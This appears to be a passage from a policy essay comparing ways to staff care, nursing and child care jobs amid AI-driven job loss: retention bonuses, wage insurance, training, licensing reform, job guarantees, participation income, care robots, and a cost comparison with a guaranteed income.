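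A retention bonus also goes to people who would have stayed without it. Of every 100 teachers in the Virginia child care centers, 85 earned the full bonus, which cost $127,500, and about 70 of them would have stayed anyway. The county therefore spent about $8,500 for each additional teacher who stayed. For each additional assistant teacher, it spent about $5,300.

In Louisiana, extra pay at a similar yearly rate had no detectable effect on whether teachers left. The trial covered 8,093 teachers in 544 centers, and the $2,080 supplement added about $1 to a median wage of $12 an hour. The estimates are consistent with a reduction of roughly a fifth in the risk of leaving, but they rule out a reduction close to the halving in Virginia. Thibodeaux and colleagues say the Virginia study did not randomly assign the bonus itself, but Bassok and colleagues describe the lottery in detail, so this criticism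 is not a good reason to dismiss the study.

Several differences between the two programs could matter. Virginia's teachers got a separate payment with a visible deadline, while Louisiana's got a slightly bigger paycheck. Of the Virginia teachers who answered a survey, 98 percent said the payment made them feel their hard work was valued. The Virginia trial lasted only eight months, too short to show whether the bonus prevented resignations or just delayed them. The same lottery selected sites for a wider program of improvements, which may account for some of the effect. Louisiana ran its trial from 2022 to 2024, when shops and restaurants had been raising pay quickly to attract the same workers.

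Colorado's result lies between them. After one year, 76 percent of teachers in centers with the raise were still there, compared with 69 percent in the other centers. Only 74 centers took part, and the difference is not statistically significant. By the second year the gap had shrunk to 3 points. In teachers' own reports, 89 percent of those with the raise were still at their center after a year, compared with 78 percent of those without it, and that difference is significant.

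The Colorado raise also led fewer teachers to hold a second job, and their household income did not rise significantly even though their wages did. This income effect can help child care centers, since a teacher who gives up an evening shift at a shop may be less tired and more willing to stay, but it leaves the shop with a vacancy.

Washington's payments were about as large as a guaranteed income of $1,000 a month, but only people working in early education could get them. After three years the city had 341 more educators than it would otherwise have had. If the average payment was $12,000, paying 4,000 educators cost about $48 million a year, or about $140,000 per additional educator. That is very expensive if the only goal is recruitment, but less so if the government also wants to raise the incomes of existing educators, who received most of the money. A national program would probably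 increase staffing by a smaller percentage, because it couldn't draw workers from surrounding suburbs as a city can.

While Washington, D.C., paid educators directly, the wages that employers reported hardly changed, so there is no sign that employers used the public payments to cut wages, as some people fear. When the city later sent the money through employers' payrolls, reported wages rose by $179 a week.

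Larger raises seem to work better for schoolteachers too. Zamarro, Camp and colleagues (2026) found in *Raising the Floor* that after a law raised teachers' salaries across Arkansas, those who received the largest increases were the most likely to stay in their districts. The effect may fade as inflation erodes the raise, so a government that sets a care bonus in dollars needs to increase it regularly and secure lasting funding. Virginia expanded its bonus until it reached about 16,000 educators in a year, then ended the program in 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Education's *RecognizeB5*.

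### Helping displaced workers take the jobs

Bonuses mainly keep people who already work in essential jobs. But for a displaced office worker, the care jobs she could start soon usually pay less than her old one. Wage insurance covers part of that loss for a limited time. Dynan and colleagues explain that under the American program for workers displaced by trade, people aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years.

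An administrative assistant who becomes a home care aide loses $12,560 a year at median pay, and wage insurance would replace half of that, or $6,280. Unlike a guaranteed income, it would pay her only if she worked, so it would reward her for taking the job.

The best American evidence on wage insurance comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), which used the US program's age limit to compare workers just above and just below 50. Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more in the years after losing their old ones. Anthropic notes that the program appears to pay for itself, because the government saves on unemployment benefits and collects more income tax.

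Earlier results from Canada and Germany were weaker. A Canadian randomized trial offered displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they took a full-time job within 26 weeks, but it raised full-time employment only slightly (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001). Germany's scheme for older workers attracted few people. The American program may have done better because it served people whose industries were shrinking and who had little hope of earning their old wage again. Office workers whose occupation AI has taken over may be in the same position, but those who expect the market to recover may prefer to wait.

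Wage insurance does not favor essential work. The former assistant would get the same $6,280 if she took a job in a clothes shop at the same wage. A government could change this by covering a larger share of lost wages for people who move into occupations that are short of staff. If her agency gives her a $1,000 raise, she loses $500 of insurance, a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, which weakens her reason to train as a practical nurse. An aide who has done the same job for ten years at the same wage gets no supplement. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes wage insurance for older workers displaced by AI and apprenticeships in health, child care and elder care.

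Training has a mixed record in the United States, but sector programs have done well in randomized trials. These programs choose an industry that is hiring, screen applicants, teach the skills its employers want, and help with problems such as childcare. Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed these trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found large, lasting earnings gains, which came mainly from participants moving into better-paid jobs.

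That mechanism limits what training can do for home care. A clerk who trains as a practical nurse can raise her pay by about 30 percent, but training as an aide lowers it. Training will fill aide jobs only if pay rises as well. Good results for people who passed an entry test also do not show what would happen if a program had to accept everyone whom AI displaced. Dynan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of Italian jobseekers, which suggests that retraining works best when the new occupation fits how people see themselves. For example, a former accountant may qualify as an aide within weeks but still not think of it as a job for someone like him.

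Easier licensing costs the government very little. Anthropic proposes giving federal money to states that recognize each other's licenses or shorten the path to qualification, while keeping the rules on what license holders may do and who supervises them. It cites research finding that licensing reduces employment and raises prices without a matching benefit to the public. But that finding is an average over many occupations, so it may not hold for jobs such as nursing, where incompetence can do more harm than it does in floristry.

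Many states belong to a compact that lets nurses practice in any member state with one license. DePasquale and Stange (2016), in *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation*, found no sign that joining the compact increased the number of nurses working or their movement between states. Recognizing out-of-state licenses could still help in a sudden emergency. Over several years, adding places in nursing colleges would probably help more.

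### Linking income support to needed work

A government could also tie some of the income support to essential jobs. The monthly payments that Anthropic proposes for severe unemployment would be larger for people who take jobs in understaffed fields, including health care, education, child and elder care, infrastructure and public safety. The proposal does not specify the size of this supplement or how long it would last.

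Unlike wage insurance, the supplement makes a shortage job more attractive than both unemployment and other work. Its weakness is that it goes only to newcomers. Suppose a former clerk gets $300 a month on top of her wage as an aide. Her experienced colleague, who has never been unemployed, earns $3,600 a year less for the same shifts. The colleague might resent this or look for a way to qualify. If three newcomers join a care home and two experienced aides leave, the home gains one worker but loses years of experience. Paying the supplement to everyone in the occupation solves this but makes it an ordinary bonus.

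Governments could create jobs directly. Dynan and colleagues suggest public jobs caring for older people and children if AI leaves the country with a lasting shortage of work. They prefer care to construction, which now requires more skilled labor and equipment than it did in the 1930s. Many care tasks need little training or capital, and the work has an obvious purpose. Many older people will also want help that they can't afford, so public carers would add to private care instead of replacing it.

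The scale has a precedent. In the 1930s, the Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people out of a labor force of about 50 million. The same share today would be about 10 million people, more than twice the number of home health and personal care aides. Guaranteed public jobs also seem fairly popular. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39 percent preferred them in a world where machines do most paid work, and 31 percent preferred a monthly payment to every adult.

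The best recent test is a much smaller program in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, which in 2020 began offering a guaranteed job to every long-term unemployed resident. Kasy and Lehner (2022), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly assigned people to start earlier or later and found that the jobs improved participants' incomes and well-being. The participants did many kinds of work, so the study does not show whether such a program could staff a care home.

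Public care jobs could also draw staff away from existing employers. If a city offers $20 an hour to visit lonely pensioners while a nursing home pays $17 for lifting patients at night, aides will move to the city's program, and the patients who need the most help will lose it. To prevent this, the program would have to fill posts in existing homes, or the government would have to pay those homes more. Managers must also be free to turn people away, because someone who takes the job only to keep an income may be careless with a frail patient.

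### Participation income and the cost of checking

In *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a basic payment for everyone who contributed to society. Paid work, studying, looking for a job, caring for a child or an elderly relative, and recognized volunteering would all count. People who could not take part because of illness or disability would still qualify. In *Inequality* (2015), Atkinson suggested a standard of about 35 hours a week, which people could reach by combining activities.

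A participation income gives an aide a stronger reason to keep working than a guaranteed income does, because she loses the payment as well as her wage if she stops work and does none of the other qualifying activities. The payment also goes to people who look after a parent at home, which reduces the number of aides the country needs. But an aide keeps her payment if she takes an office job or becomes a full-time student, and in both cases the care home still loses her.

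De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, argue that strict conditions would be expensive and intrusive to enforce, because officials would have to check, for example, whether a man really spends 35 hours a week caring for his mother. If almost any activity counts, they argue, the policy becomes a UBI with extra paperwork. Conditions can also turn into compulsion. An aide who needs the payment can't easily leave an employer who bullies her, and a future government could remove study or family care from the list of qualifying activities.

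Experience with work requirements partly supports this objection. In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. About 18,000 people lost their coverage within months. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019) found no increase in employment, and found that more than 95 percent of the people the rule targeted seemed to meet it already or qualify for an exemption. Many lost their insurance because they failed to report their activities.

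Supporters of a participation income can reply that governments already hold most of the proof that people are participating. Payroll records identify employees and college records identify students, so officials would need to question only the minority without such records. Arkansas made people report their own activities when it could have made more use of data. Atkinson's own reason for requiring participation was political. He argued that voters who reject unconditional payments might accept payments in return for a contribution. This is plausible, but automatic checks would be hardest for carers at home and volunteers, whose unpaid work a participation income is supposed to recognize.

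A work requirement is much easier to defend on a supplement than on the money people live on. If every displaced worker has a secure basic payment and those who work in care get more, an aide with a bad employer can leave without going hungry. Officials can use payroll records to check who qualifies for the supplement, and if they wrongly deny it to her, she can still pay her rent.

### When to automate the job itself

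All these measures try to attract people to the work. Sometimes automating part of the work is better, especially where higher pay brings in few workers. If nurses respond to higher pay as weakly as they did in the veterans' hospitals, a hospital would need to raise pay by 50 percent to get 5 percent more nursing. Software that cut the time nurses spend on records by a seventh would free about 5 percent of their working time, if records still take up 35 percent of it.

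Evidence from Japan suggests that care robots improve working conditions more than they replace staff. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found higher employment and better retention in nursing homes with robots. The monthly wages of regular nurses fell in these homes, possibly because monitoring systems reduced the number of night shifts. The same team's later paper, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), followed homes over time and again found higher employment and retention after they adopted robots, with the strongest link for monitoring robots. Fewer residents had pressure sores, and staff spent more time on tasks that need human contact.

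The 2025 results are associations, and well-managed homes may both buy robots and keep their staff. The earlier study handles this problem better because it uses differences in regional subsidies. Neither study found that a home could run with far fewer people, but for staffing, retention may be enough to justify buying robots.

Suppose a hypothetical home has 20 aides, 8 of them leave each year, and replacing each one costs $5,000. Lifts and sensors that cost $10,000 a year would pay for themselves if two more aides stayed because of them. Paying each aide a $3,000 bonus would cost $60,000 and save the home only $40,000 even if nobody left. This comparison leaves out the value of the bonus to the aides and of steady care to the residents, but it shows why a home should look for cheap ways to make the job less painful before it relies on bonuses alone.

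Replacing the worker completely makes sense when the people served want the result and don't need the contact. It makes no difference to a supermarket who drives its flour between two warehouses, but a dialysis patient may need the driver's help on the steps. Employers should also keep their staff until the machine works. If a farm region lets its pickers go because a harvesting robot is due next year, and the robot comes two years late, the region loses two crops and may not get the pickers back.

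### What a bonus costs beside a guaranteed income

A yearly bonus of $3,000 for one million care workers costs $3 billion, while paying each of them $1,000 a month costs $12 billion a year. The table shows what each policy does, before taxes, for an aide who earns $34,900 and could earn the same in a shop.

| Policy | Gain from choosing care over the shop | Gain from choosing care over no work | Yearly cost for one million care workers |
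|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income of $12,000 | $0 | $34,900 | $12 billion |
| Care bonus of $3,000 | $3,000 | $37,900 | $3 billion |
| Both | $3,000 | $37,900 | $15 billion |
| Participation income of $12,000 | $0 | $46,900, unless she studies or cares for family | $12 billion |

Of the three single policies, the bonus is the cheapest and the only one that favors care over other jobs. It does nothing for a displaced clerk who hasn't found work, so it can't replace income support. But it would add little to the cost of a large income support program. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than 1,000 times as much as the bonus for one million workers.

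Whether a $3,000 bonus is enough is much less certain. It would raise the aide's pay by 8.6 percent, almost the same proportion as the Louisiana supplement that had no detectable effect. If the guaranteed income led 7 percent of aides to leave and each 1 percent of extra pay attracted 1 percent more workers, a bonus of about $2,400 would attract enough workers to replace them. If each 1 percent attracted only half as many, the bonus would have to be about $4,900. If aides responded as weakly as the veterans' hospital nurses did, it would have to exceed $24,000, twice the guaranteed income. A government could measure the response by starting the bonus in some regions a year before any universal payment and counting how many more aides stay.
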